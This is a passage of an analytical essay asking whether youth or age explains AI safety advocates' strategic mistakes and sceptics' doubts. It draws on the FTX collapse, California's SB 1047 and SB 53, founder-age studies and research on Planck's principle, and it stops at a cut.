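Older sceptics have a more specific claim to be heard because they have seen AI fall short of confident forecasts before. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In the 1980s companies spent heavily on expert systems, programs that followed hand-written rules, but the boom collapsed towards the end of the decade.

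Few people working today remember the earlier AI booms. Anyone who was 25 in 1987, when the market for specialised AI computers crashed, is now about 64. Carol, the 45-year-old electrical engineer in the earlier example, was in primary school at the time. Most people whom critics would call experienced know those booms only from reading about them, as the young do.

The Good Judgment Project trained volunteers to ask how often similar events had happened in the past, and the training improved their accuracy. Anyone who forecasts AGI should know that people have been predicting it wrongly since the 1960s. But a 22-year-old can read that history too, so it is a reason to consult the past record and only indirectly a reason to defer to older people.

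Two or three booms, decades apart and built on different technologies, are also a small sample compared with the hundreds of cases from which a nurse learns to recognise an infection. And any invention that people have wanted for a long time will have been wrongly predicted many times before it works.

The usual reply is that past disappointments have made veterans expect too little of AI. Mellers and colleagues describe a similar effect in intelligence analysts, who become quicker to raise the alarm after being blamed for missing a threat, as with the attacks of 11 September 2001, and slower after being blamed for a false alarm, as with Iraq's weapons. A researcher embarrassed in the 1980s might likewise dismiss the next boom. Geoffrey Hinton, who lived through the slump, thought until quite recently that machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 years away.

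In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, years in the field had no significant effect on the dates people forecast. If veterans had drawn a special lesson from the past, their forecasts should have differed from everyone else's. The result therefore counts against both the argument that they drew the right lesson and the reply that they drew the wrong one. However, the survey may have missed the most disillusioned veterans, because many of them presumably left AI research during the slump and no longer publish at its conferences.

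Younger people can also read too much into what they have seen. Before o3 appeared, the median forecast for FrontierMath in the AI Digest survey was about 30% below the eventual score. After o3's surprising result, the median of new forecasts was about 10% too high. People who joined the AI safety community in 2022 have seen almost nothing but rapid progress, and they might be as slow to notice a stall as some veterans were to notice the boom.

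## Whether inexperience leads to naive strategy

Someone can forecast AI progress well and still plan badly, because a plan's success also depends on how other people react to it. A naive strategy is one that misjudges how governments, companies or the public will respond. Critics of the community's political mistakes mostly accuse it of such misjudgments, and some blame its youth or lack of outside experience.

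A bold strategy can fail without being naive. Suppose two groups campaign for the same bill, which has about a 15% chance of becoming law, and the governor vetoes it. The first group knew the odds and thought the law would be worth the effort anyway. The second thought the chance was 80%, because its arguments were good and it had not expected companies to lobby against them. Only the second group was naive. A naive plan can also succeed by luck. To judge a strategy fairly, we need to know what its planners expected, and campaigners seldom publish that in advance.

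### The mistakes insiders admit

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, conducted for the non-profit FAR AI between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean asked them, among other things, whether the community had made any big mistakes. The table lists the main complaints, each with a cause that at least one interviewee suggested.

| Complaint | Interviewees | Suggested cause |
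|---|---|---|
| Too much theory, too little evidence | 9 | Early researchers had no capable general-purpose models to test |
| Insularity | 8 | Some members wanted to work only with like-minded people |
| Poor communication with outsiders | 6 | None given |
| Helping to bring about the leading AI companies | 5 | Faith in clever plans behind the scenes |
| Too little independent thought | 4 | Hero worship of a few leading thinkers |
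| Closeness to the AI companies | 3 | Many safety researchers work there |
| Late attention to policy and the public | 3 | Mistrust of governments, and a preference for enjoyable technical work |

Nobody in McLean's account blamed any of these faults on youth or inexperience. The researcher Richard Ngo came closest when he listed the recruitment of high school students among the signs that the community seeks power, but he was criticizing the recruiters rather than the students.

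This silence is only weak evidence against the critics. McLean asked what the mistakes were but did not systematically ask what caused them. The interviewees all took the danger from AI seriously, and members of a young community may not notice its youth. McLean also chose them partly for their seniority, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, although several interviewees criticised it. The numbers are minimums, because not every topic came up in every interview.

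Several of the complaints are not about naive strategy. Relying too much on theory is a fault in research. Whether the community's messages were too extreme depends on how the public reacted, and the interviewees disagreed about that. Four thought some people pushed views that were too extreme or weird, but David Krueger thought the community was too timid, because blunt talk of AI taking over gets attention and conveys the concern clearly.

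The clearest candidate for a naive strategy is the community's part in creating the AI companies. Concern about safety helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, said the community helped found OpenAI and Anthropic with the idea that they would voluntarily build AI safely. If the result was a faster and more reckless race, the planners badly misjudged how companies behave under competition. But they were not all young or new to business. When OpenAI started in 2015, Sam Altman was 30, but Elon Musk was 44 and had already built several companies. It is also uncertain whether founding OpenAI was a mistake. One interviewee thought its effect might be positive overall, because ChatGPT got policymakers interested in AI.

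### Insularity and a narrow base

Insularity could produce naive strategy at any age, since people who talk mostly to each other get little practice at predicting how others will react. Transformer's article on the field's insularity describes researchers, funders and company staff who often live and work in the same few buildings, and warns that they may mistake groupthink for truth. For example, academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to one popular branch of AI safety research keep reinventing existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream conferences.

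Krueger asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at academic conferences. They tended to give three reasons: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy or did not want to. Only the second reason comes from inexperience. Another reason to skip conferences is that they are slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest take about three months, which is a long time in AI. A 50-year-old who expected AGI within two years would have the same reason to skip them.

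Readers who commented on the Transformer article thought much of the criticism was out of date. One pointed out that most MATS fellows now publish at a main conference and that the British government's AI Security Institute has been funding academics. Another said that training organisations now deliberately recruit outside EA and rationalist circles.

The community's political base is still small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in April 2026, describes a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Meanwhile, a network of political groups backed by investors and AI executives had reported raising more than $75 million. According to Transformer, the community had for years worked mainly through researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach directly.

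The AI safety community deliberately avoided publicity because members feared it would set off a race to build superintelligence. They had some reason for this fear, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller about the dangers of superintelligence helped inspire OpenAI. The policy may have been wrong, but its supporters had thought about how outsiders would respond.

The commentator Anton Leicht opposes building a mass movement. Leicht thinks the AI safety community's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could destroy both. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that organised groups of voters will shape the result. Each is predicting how politicians will behave, and one of them may well be naive, but their ages are no guide to which.

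Long experience in communication does not guarantee good judgement about strategy either. John Sherman had worked in television and video production for decades before the Center for AI Safety hired him as director of public engagement. The two parted ways just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which Sherman told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the companies' labs down. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the technology down. He clearly misjudged his audience, but this is only one case, and experience in television differs from experience in political advocacy.

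### The collapse of FTX

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange started in 2019 by Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent supporter of EA. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* reports that its charitable arm, the Future Fund, gave more than $160 million to EA causes in under nine months of 2022. That November, when Bankman-Fried was 30, FTX went bankrupt, and more than $8 billion of its customers' money was gone. A jury convicted him of fraud the following year.

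Critics can cite John Ray, who had more than 40 years of legal and restructuring experience when he took over as chief executive of FTX. In *Testimony of Mr. John J. Ray III* (2022), he told Congress that the collapse seemed to stem from a few "grossly inexperienced and unsophisticated individuals" who had complete control. FTX lacked the finance and risk staff normal for a company of its size. Senior managers could access customers' assets without safeguards to stop them from diverting the money, and Alameda, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, could borrow from the exchange without effective limits.

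But Ray also called the affair "plain old embezzlement", according to Scripps News' *FTX CEO Testifies Collapse Was 'Plain Old Embezzlement'*. Inexperience can explain bad bookkeeping, but it does not explain spending other people's money well. Bankman-Fried had also heard of financial controls. TIME reports that colleagues at Alameda tried to introduce basic ones in 2018, and that one of them found he had taken dangerous shortcuts and often hidden them. Four executives asked him to resign. He refused, and they left, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees. Older executives also commit fraud. Ray had previously worked on the bankruptcy of Enron, whose chairman, Kenneth Lay, was 59 when it collapsed.

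The more important question for the community is why it trusted FTX, and experienced investors judged the company no better. Sequoia Capital, which had invested in technology companies since 1972, wrote off $214 million. *VC giant Sequoia writes down $214 million investment in FTX to zero* (Mollman, 2022) quotes the firm's assurance that it had carried out a "rigorous due diligence process". The Block's *Sequoia Capital apologizes to investors after $150 million FTX loss* (2022) reports that within two weeks Sequoia's partners had apologised to investors, promised to improve that process and said they believed Bankman-Fried had misled them.

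Temasek, Singapore's state-owned investment company, lost $275 million on FTX. Temasek's *FTX Statement and FAQs* (2022) describes an investigation of FTX that took about eight months. The company reviewed audited accounts that showed a profit, hired outside lawyers and cybersecurity specialists, and interviewed employees and other investors. It also asked about FTX's relationship with Alameda and received contractually binding assurances. Temasek had noticed that FTX's leadership was young and pressed it to appoint experienced executives to its legal and regulatory teams. FTX did so, but neither the investigation nor the appointments exposed the fraud.

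Investors gave FTX their money without having seats on its board. Fortune's *Tech venture capital fueled FTX’s rise* (2022) argues that investors with board seats would quite plausibly have discovered the loans to Alameda. Temasek says its stake of about 1% did not entitle it to a seat.

According to TIME, former colleagues of Bankman-Fried and others warned several EA leaders in 2018 and 2019 that he was dishonest, and TIME's sources say that the leaders played the warnings down. Two of the leaders declined to answer detailed questions while an independent investigation was under way, and a third did not reply. No one who gave a warning had foreseen a fraud on this scale. A former Alameda employee notes in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* that people who left before FTX existed could not have known at first hand about its improper dealings with Alameda. Still, members of the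 movement who had worked with Bankman-Fried distrusted him three years before Temasek's investigators decided that they could rely on him. Having worked with him seems to have been more useful for judging his honesty than long experience of investing.

The investors did do better at limiting their losses. Temasek's stake had cost 0.09% of its portfolio, and Sequoia's main holding was less than 3% of the fund that held it. A charity that had hired staff because of a Future Fund grant had no such protection. If the community was naive about FTX, its error was to plan around one donor whose wealth came from a three-year-old company in a volatile industry. More experienced managers might well have avoided that error, even if they had been just as wrong about Bankman-Fried.

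### Encode and the California bills

Encode AI is a youth-led non-profit that Sneha Revanur founded as a teenager. It has campaigned for two California bills on the most advanced AI models, both by state senator Scott Wiener.

The first, SB 1047, would have imposed the strictest AI safety rules in the country. Tech Policy Press' *California signed a landmark AI safety law* reports that the bill passed the legislature easily in 2024 despite fierce opposition from technology groups. Former US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also objected. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it, writing that a law aimed only at the most advanced models could give the public a false sense of security.

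Newsom signed the second bill, SB 53, a year later. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presents the law as protecting the public while helping the industry grow. It requires large developers to disclose the measures they take to prevent catastrophes, and it sets up a public computing service for researchers and start-ups.

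The young organisers were only a year older the second time, so their age can't explain why one bill failed and the other passed. The bill had changed. Encode AI itself says that SB 53 wrote into law commitments the largest companies had already made voluntarily. After the veto, Newsom had convened a group of experts to recommend workable rules. A press release from the California State Senate names Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, as one of the group's leaders. The industry was also less hostile. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that Anthropic, which had supported SB 1047 only cautiously, was the first major developer to endorse SB 53, and that Meta called the law a positive step.

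Even the campaign that failed is hard to call naive. The campaigners judged the legislature correctly and lost to Governor Newsom's veto, which they may have known was likely. If they misjudged Newsom, so did Wiener, who was 54 and had been in the state senate for more than seven years. Newsom also used his veto message to announce the expert group whose work led to SB 53, so the defeat contributed to the later success.

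Encode shared the formal sponsorship of SB 53 with two other organisations, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) credits a multi-year campaign led jointly by the sponsors and Wiener. The group's parent organisation, the Economic Security Project (2025), adds that AI companies, researchers, celebrities and civil society groups backed the bill. Encode's most distinctive contribution seems to have been a coalition of more than 20 technology and youth safety groups that wrote to Newsom in support. KQED describes Encode as one of the main forces behind it. The groups argued that children would be safer today if social media had faced basic rules from the start, an argument that young people can make with some authority.

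Nobody has measured how much each ally mattered, and most accounts of the campaign come from participants. Encode was probably easier to replace than its senior allies, since the bill needed a legislator and Wiener could perhaps have found another youth group. But Encode's reliance on those allies counts against the charge of naivety. It found an experienced senator, established partners and a cause that parents already cared about, whereas a naive campaigner would have expected good arguments to be enough.

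Other young campaigners also connect extreme risks with everyday ones. *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users* (Gold, 2026) lists one group's main goals as preventing catastrophe, letting states pass their own AI laws, protecting people from digital fakes, and promoting designs that help and protect users. This mix of goals is close to that of the broad alliance McCoy wants the rest of the community to build.

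### What the ages of company founders show

Two cases can't establish a general pattern, and no large study seems to compare the strategies of older and younger advocates. The best evidence on age and performance comes from business. *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined official US records on companies, their owners and their workers, covering about 2.7 million people who founded companies between 2007 and 2014 and hired at least one employee.

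Founders of the fastest-growing 0.1% of companies were 45.0 years old on average when they started them, compared with about 42 for founders in general. The results were similar in high-technology industries, in regions known for start-ups and among founders who sold their companies or took them public. Temasek defended its investment in FTX partly by pointing out that young founders had created many large technology companies. That is true, but investors who prefer young founders for that reason are generalising from famous exceptions.

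Founders who had worked in the same industry for at least three years were about 85% more likely to build one of the fastest-growing companies than founders with no such experience. Bankman-Fried had some relevant experience by this standard, since he had worked for a trading firm before starting Alameda, but it evidently did not make him trustworthy with other people's money.

For the community, the effect of industry experience matters more than the average age. If advocacy works like business, a 30-year-old who has spent five years on a legislature's staff should run a better campaign than a 50-year-old who has spent 25 years writing software. The finding supports employers who complain that few applicants have worked in government, but it gives much less support to critics who only point out that the staff are young.

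Founding a company is an imperfect guide to advocacy, however. Older founders often have more savings and business contacts, so part of their advantage may come from money and connections rather than better judgement. A campaigner paid by a grant needs savings less, though contacts matter at least as much in politics. A start-up can grow quickly by pleasing a small share of customers, whereas a bill needs a majority of lawmakers and usually a governor's signature, and may face well-funded opponents. Founders also see every month whether sales are rising, while advocates may wait years to learn whether a strategy worked, and people learn poorly from experience when feedback is so slow.

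Advocates have to satisfy many powerful people, which suggests that experience is more valuable in advocacy than in business, but they also get slow feedback, which suggests that they learn less from experience. The founder study makes it plausible that relevant experience helps campaigners, but it can't show how much.

### Trying what insiders have written off

Defenders of the young can reply that experience also teaches people what not to attempt, and that some of those lessons are wrong or out of date. The community's history gives this some support. According to three of McLean's interviewees, its members long underestimated what policy and public pressure could achieve. Many thought government was a dead end and technical research was the only hope. Encode's founder, a teenager fairly new to the community, went into politics anyway. By early 2026 even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares,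 two of its best-known veterans, had turned to public outreach and met Senator Bernie Sanders.

Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a programme that trains online video makers to explain AI risk, told Transformer that people in the field tend not to try things without firm proof that they will work. This caution is nearly the opposite of the rashness that critics associate with youth. Singh's remark also suggests that newcomers of any age are useful because they are outsiders. Sherman, who knew nothing about AI until a few years ago, agrees with Singh that the community should talk to ordinary people about what already worries them.

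A success of this kind does not prove that the newcomers had better judgement, though. Suppose that insiders correctly give an approach a 5% chance, and that 20 inexperienced groups try it independently because each thinks it will probably work. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

All 20 groups would have been naive, though people would probably remember the one that succeeded as visionary. The community could still benefit from their optimism if the 19 failures did little harm. That is a reasonable assumption for research projects, where a failed experiment mostly wastes the time of the people who ran it. It is riskier in politics, where one group's blunder can make officials less willing to listen to the others.

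## Whether older scientists resist new ideas

The argument for discounting prominent AI sceptics' doubts because of their age assumes that older people resist new ideas. Researchers have been testing this assumption on scientists since at least the 1970s, and their results depend heavily on how they define resistance.

### Planck, Kuhn and three kinds of openness

Planck's principle is named after Max Planck, the physicist whose work began quantum theory. He wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth does not win by convincing its opponents, "but rather because its opponents eventually die" and a generation that grew up with it takes over.

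Planck's own career is a poor example of a new idea winning because its opponents died. An essay in Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014) suggests that his remark came from the resistance he met over quantum theory, whose first equation he wrote down at 42. In his autobiography, though, the remark follows an earlier dispute about the second law of thermodynamics. The sociologist Peter Messeri pointed out that Planck won that dispute in little more than ten years, which is too fast for a generation to die off. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading opponent, was only five years older than Planck, while Ludwig Boltzmann, who helped persuade physicists, was 14 years older.

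The historian Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that the people who invent a new paradigm, meaning a new framework for a whole field, have almost always been very young or very new to that field, because they are less committed to its old rules. A chemist who moves into biology at 50 would count as new. Kuhn also quoted Planck's remark, but he thought that most scientists could be persuaded in the end, even if some older ones held out for life.

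Planck was writing about who accepts new theories and Kuhn, in this passage, about who invents them. Many recent studies instead measure whether scientists try out new ideas in their own work. A geologist who was 60 in 1970 might have read the evidence and accepted that continents move, but kept mapping rocks with the methods she learned as a student and never discovered anything about the movement herself. She would count as open to new ideas in a study of beliefs but not in a study of research methods.

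According to the mirror argument, sceptics are refusing to believe something, so the most relevant studies are those on whether scientists accept new ideas. These are also the oldest and smallest studies.

### Who accepts new theories

In the best-known test, *Planck's Principle* (1978), David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond traced when British scientists accepted evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. The small minority who still rejected it after 1869 were, on average, almost ten years older than those who had accepted it. Among those who had accepted it by then, age was unrelated to how quickly they did so. Later writers have cited the paper both for and against Planck's principle.

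In *Planck's Principle Revisited* (1995), Sharon Levin, Paula Stephan and Mary Walker studied 78 scientists over the years 1859 to 1869 and found that age had no influence on acceptance, according to Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities. The dates suggest that the study also concerned the reception of Darwin, so it can serve as a check on the earlier result but not as an independent test of the principle. A sample of 78 could also be too small to detect a moderate effect.

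Messeri's study, *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories* (1988), covers plate tectonics, the theory that large moving plates make up the earth's crust. He read the publications of 96 North American earth scientists and recorded the year each began to assume in their work that continents move. Most geologists rejected that idea until discoveries on the sea floor and elsewhere persuaded them in 1966 and 1967. The few scientists who had adopted it by 1963 were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not, and in 1964 the difference was 23 years. The gap began to narrow only in 1966 and then reversed, with younger scientists adopting the idea sooner.

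Messeri explained this by the risk to early supporters. Endorsing a theory that colleagues thought absurd could ruin a young geologist's career, while an established professor could withstand the embarrassment. Once the theory became respectable, that risk disappeared, and younger scientists adopted it faster because they were less attached to the old view. Messeri found the same sequence in earlier research on eighteenth-century chemistry. The first converts to Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory, in the 1770s, were middle-aged men with close ties to him, and younger chemists took the lead only after 1785.

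Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, write that tests have given "little empirical support" to the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories. That seems fair, but the three papers they cite for it are weaker evidence than they might appear. Hull and colleagues found some support for the principle in their older holdouts. Levin and colleagues seem to have studied the same episode. The third paper, by Geoffrey Gorham (1991), is about one physicist, James Jeans, who converted to quantum theory. Messeri's study, which is not among the three, counts more strongly against the principle than any of them. (The main subject of Azoulay and colleagues is what happens to a field after a leading scientist dies, which tests a different version of Planck's claim.)

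Part of the history of AI safety fits Messeri's explanation. For years, academics who warned about superintelligence risked looking foolish, and two of the best known, Bostrom and Russell, already had secure positions. Many of the young people who joined them had little academic standing to lose, since they worked at institutions the community had built. If Messeri is right, the average age of academics who accept the concern should have fallen as it became more respectable. Nobody seems to have checked this, and surveys comparing AI researchers' views by age have had mixed results.

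### Who tries new ideas

The evidence that age matters is stronger here. Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019), in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, analysed the text of 20 million biomedical articles. Physics Today's *young scientists more likely to create and adopt innovative ideas* (2015) describes the method. A computer program found the most common one-, two- and three-word phrases in titles and abstracts and looked up when each first appeared. A paper counted as trying a new idea if it used one of these phrases soon after the phrase first appeared. For example, a paper that mentioned the "polymerase chain reaction", a way of copying DNA, would count as innovative in the 1980s but not in 2008.

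Scientists were significantly more likely to use new ideas in the first 10 to 15 years of their careers than later. But the teams most likely to use them had a young first author and a more experienced last author. In biomedicine, the first author is normally the junior scientist who did the research, and the last author heads the laboratory. So older scientists supervised much of the most adventurous work, which they would be unlikely to do if they were hostile to new ideas in general.

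*Old and Connected versus Young and Creative* (Cheng and Weinberg, 2024) likewise found that young scientists were more open to adopting important new ideas. But the ideas that spread furthest came from mid-career innovators, who were better connected.

The largest recent study, *Aging and the narrowing of scientific innovation*, drew much more attention. Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans published it in May 2026. They followed 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020, according to a University of Chicago article, *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026). As their careers went on, the scientists became better at linking ideas that nobody had connected before, but less likely to produce "disruptive" work, which replaces established ideas. The average age of the works they cited also rose by about a month for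 each year of their careers. Evans told Steimer that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them".

A three-year change in the age of references is poor evidence of immunity to new ideas. Much therefore depends on the measure of disruption, which compares three groups of later papers: those that cite the paper in question but none of its references (*i*), those that cite both (*j*), and those that cite only the references (*k*). The score is

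D = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*),

which runs from −1 to 1. Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, call the underlying assumption reasonable: if people cite a paper without its references, it has apparently broken with earlier work.

Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject that inference. A paper cited by only three others can score (2 − 1) / 3 ≈ 0.33 without being a breakthrough. They also recalculated the results by country from the original data and found Iraq and Nigeria at the top, with positive scores for 57.5% and 56% of their papers. China's share was 26.9%, although researchers in all three countries had been publishing for a little over five years on average. Youth therefore cannot explain the differences, and a higher rate of breakthroughs in Iraq is unlikely to explain them either. Larrègue and Gingras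 suggest that researchers in small or poorly funded systems may cite differently, for example by replacing international references with local ones.

Larrègue and Gingras also dispute Cui and colleagues' claim that American scientists began to cite older work because the United States ended mandatory retirement for professors in 1994. References were already getting older well before then. Between 1995 and 2024, their average age was almost identical in the two countries that Cui and colleagues compared, at 10 years in the United States and 9.9 in the United Kingdom.

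An earlier re-test, *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025), concluded that the index may mostly measure how well an idea generalises, rather than whether it founds a new paradigm. But scores on all the re-test's measures fell with academic age when at least ten years of citations were counted. Scientists do seem to cite older colleagues' work differently, but it is unclear how much this has to do with older scientists' openness to new ideas.

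A study published in October 2026 analyzed more than 11 million papers by about 206,000 scientists, all with careers of over 40 years, according to the Chinese news report *资深科学家的颠覆性成果“更长久”* (王 [Wang], 2026). As in the earlier study, scientists became less likely to publish a highly disruptive paper as their careers went on. But their chance of publishing one that later work did not displace rose from about 1% early in their careers to about 2.2% after 40 years. *Experienced scientists produce more persistently disruptive research, finds study* (Physics World, 2026) presents this as a challenge to the idea that scientists become less innovative with age.

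Researchers quoted in the Chinese report were more careful. Sam Arts of KU Leuven said that a paper's survival in the citation network is not the same as lasting intellectual influence. The researchers who ran the study suggested that senior scientists attract more citations, press coverage and funding, which could keep their papers prominent. Balazs Aczel of Eötvös Loránd University added that a young scientist with a disruptive idea may invite a senior colleague to co-sign the paper, so the author list can't show whose idea it was.

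Staying in one field may do more than aging to make scientists resist new ideas. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) found that scientists who kept moving between fields remained innovative, while specialists showed the familiar decline. People who change fields may be unusually curious, and their curiosity rather than the moves may keep them innovative. But the result fits Kuhn's remark about people who are new to a field, and it should worry the AI safety community as much as its critics. Of the invented people described earlier, Ines, who has spent 20 years inside the community, would be more likely to become set in her ways than Carol, an engineer of the same age who joined last year.

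### Who makes discoveries

Matthews, Calhoun and colleagues (2011) found in *The Aging of Biomedical Research in the United States* that 96 scientists who won Nobel Prizes for biomedical work between 1980 and 2010 were, on average, 41 when they did their prize-winning research. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) describes a long disagreement about age and creativity, and cites the philosopher Brad Wray, who found that middle-aged scientists made a disproportionate number of significant discoveries.

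The Nobel average age of 41 doesn't show that scientists are most creative at 41, because there may be more active scientists around that age. If people in their forties are 30% of scientists and make 30% of the discoveries, they are no more likely to make a discovery than other scientists. Wray's claim is more informative than the Nobel average because it accounts for the number of scientists in each age group.

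Scientists who make discoveries can still resist other people's ideas. Joseph Priestley isolated oxygen at 41 and then rejected Lavoisier's theory of it until he died at 70. He would count as a great innovator in a study of who makes discoveries, but as a famous holdout in a study of who accepts them. The age at which people do their best work is therefore weak evidence of whether an elderly sceptic is considering the case for AI danger fairly.

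### Why age might matter

Older scientists may avoid new methods partly because they have less time left to benefit from them. If learning a method takes two years of work and makes a scientist 10% more productive afterwards, it takes another 20 years to make up for the lost work. A 30-year-old who plans to retire at 65 should therefore learn it, but a 55-year-old should not, even if both are certain that the method is better.

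Researchers with established skills also have more to lose by switching to a new approach. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of how researchers responded to the rise of deep learning, describes a dilemma. Researchers who refuse to change at all miss the rewards of the new approach, but if they abandon their old expertise, they lose credibility and useful skills, and publish less while they retrain.

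These pressures can explain why older scientists try fewer new ideas, but they don't explain doubts about AI risk well. A retired physicist can accept that AI is dangerous without learning a new technique or giving up any income. The studies of biomedical papers and citations, which provide the strongest evidence for an age effect, therefore give little support to the mirror argument.

Reputation is a more plausible influence on belief. *On the Process of Becoming a Great Scientist* argues that established scientists become confined to their area of expertise and hear fewer direct challenges, whereas an unknown scientist has little to lose by promoting a radical idea. Einstein was a patent clerk when he did some of his best work. But reputation can also make it easier to support a new idea, as it did among the geologists Messeri studied, where it protected the senior scientists who supported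 continental movement early.

A person's public statements are probably a better guide to this kind of bias than their age. A 70-year-old who has argued for decades that machines will never understand language has a lot to lose by admitting error, unlike one who has never written about AI. A 30-year-old whose salary, friendships and published forecasts all depend on AI being dangerous would also have a lot to lose by changing sides.

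The last possibility, and the most favourable to older scientists, is that they reject more new ideas because they have seen more of them fail and have learned to recognise bad ones. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) offers a rare test of this, in which scientists rated AI-generated research ideas. Senior scientists were less willing to adopt the ideas but did not rate their quality any lower, so their reluctance evidently did not come from noticing flaws that their juniors had missed. They may have disliked taking suggestions from a machine, or already had enough projects of their own. The study measured opinions of the ideas, not whether they worked, so it can't show which group had better judgement.

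### Openness is not accuracy

Even if young people are more open to new ideas, they may not be more often right. Suppose that 100 new ideas appear in a field and that 10 of them are correct. Young scientists adopt 80% of the correct ideas and 40% of the wrong ones. Old scientists adopt 50% of the correct ideas and 10% of the wrong ones. (These figures are invented.)

| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
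| Correct ideas adopted, out of 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Wrong ideas adopted, out of 90 | 36 | 9 |
| Share of adopted ideas that are correct | 18% | 36% |
| Correct ideas missed | 2 | 5 |

Older scientists are twice as likely to be right about an idea they have adopted, but they miss five correct ideas, while younger scientists miss only two. Planck would have noticed the five that older scientists missed, while an editor who had to reject papers about the 36 wrong ideas younger scientists adopted might have complained about the young.

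Research on Planck's principle is almost entirely about the first row of the table. Hull, Messeri and the others chose theories that turned out to be right, so anyone who resisted those theories now looks obstinate. Packalen and Bhattacharya counted phrases that became common, so they left out most ideas that quickly failed. To fill in the second row, researchers would have to study failures, such as the 1989 claim to have produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, and record the ages of the scientists who believed them. Without such studies, nobody can tell whether older scientists are worse judges of new ideas or just harder to convince in general.

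The example also shows what a listener could learn from each group. Before hearing from anyone, the listener should give each idea a 10% chance of being correct. That chance rises to 36% if the old adopt the idea, but only to 18% if the young do. Rejection by the young, however, is stronger evidence than rejection by the old. The old reject 86 ideas, of which five are correct, so their rejection lowers the chance to about 6%. The young reject 56, of which two are correct, so their rejection lowers it to under 4%.

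On these figures, the argument from youth and the opposite argument, from age, are both partly right. Alarm is weaker evidence from a young researcher than from a veteran such as Hinton, and doubt is weaker evidence from a veteran than from a young researcher, though neither group's opinion is worthless.

The most relevant case for AI is one in which the young accept an idea and the old reject it. Suppose the young adopt every idea that the old adopt, plus 30 more, of which three are correct and 27 are wrong. An idea that only the young accept then has a 10% chance of being correct. The listener gave it the same chance before hearing either opinion, so the two opinions cancel out. With other figures they would not, but a listener who knew only the ages of the people on each side could not tell which side to favour.

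### When missing a true warning is costly

So far the example has ignored the cost of mistakes. Let the cost of adopting a wrong idea be 1 and the cost of missing a correct one be *L*. The young then pay 36 + 2*L* for their mistakes and the old pay 9 + 5*L*. The young do better overall if

36 + 2*L* < 9 + 5*L*, so *L* > 9.

For an ordinary scientific theory, *L* may well be less than nine. Geologists who rejected continental drift until 1967 lost some years of progress, but they could still correct their mistake. Ignoring a true warning that AI could kill everyone is different, because there may be no chance to correct that mistake. Defenders of the young can reasonably argue that a group that catches eight out of ten real dangers is worth having, even if most of its alarms are false.

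The strength of this defence depends on how people respond to an alarm. If an alarm leads a government to make AI companies disclose their safety measures, as California's SB 53 does, a false alarm does little harm and *L* is large. If it leads to a worldwide halt in AI development, a false alarm could delay new medicines for years, and *L* is much smaller. The same 18% chance of being right could justify the disclosure law but not the halt.

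High stakes can also justify acting on too many warnings. If *L* is above 27, the least harmful policy in the example is to adopt all 100 ideas, because 90 false alarms then do less harm than the young group's mistakes. A government that reasoned this way would have to act on every warning of catastrophe, including those that both the young and the old reject, and it would soon run out of money and attention. It still needs a way to tell good warnings from bad ones, and the ages of the people who give them don't help much.

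A warning also isn't more likely to be true because being wrong about it would do great harm. In the example, 36 of the 44 ideas that the young adopt are wrong, however much is at stake. So an official could think that the community is probably mistaken about AI and still support inexpensive precautions. The community's members can't use the size of the danger as a reason to be more confident that it is real.

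## What happens to a field when a leading scientist dies

If eminent scientists hold new ideas back, as Planck's remark suggests, a field should change when one of them dies. Azoulay and colleagues tested this in American biomedical research in a 2019 study that people now often cite as proof that science advances one funeral at a time.

"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" starts with 12,935 elite life scientists, about 5% of the relevant workforce. Scientists qualified by attracting exceptional funding, citations or patents, by joining the National Academy of Sciences or the National Academy of Medicine, or by winning certain awards for promising researchers. Of these "stars", 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Their median age at death was 61, and 85% died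 before 70.

### Drawing subfields and finding controls

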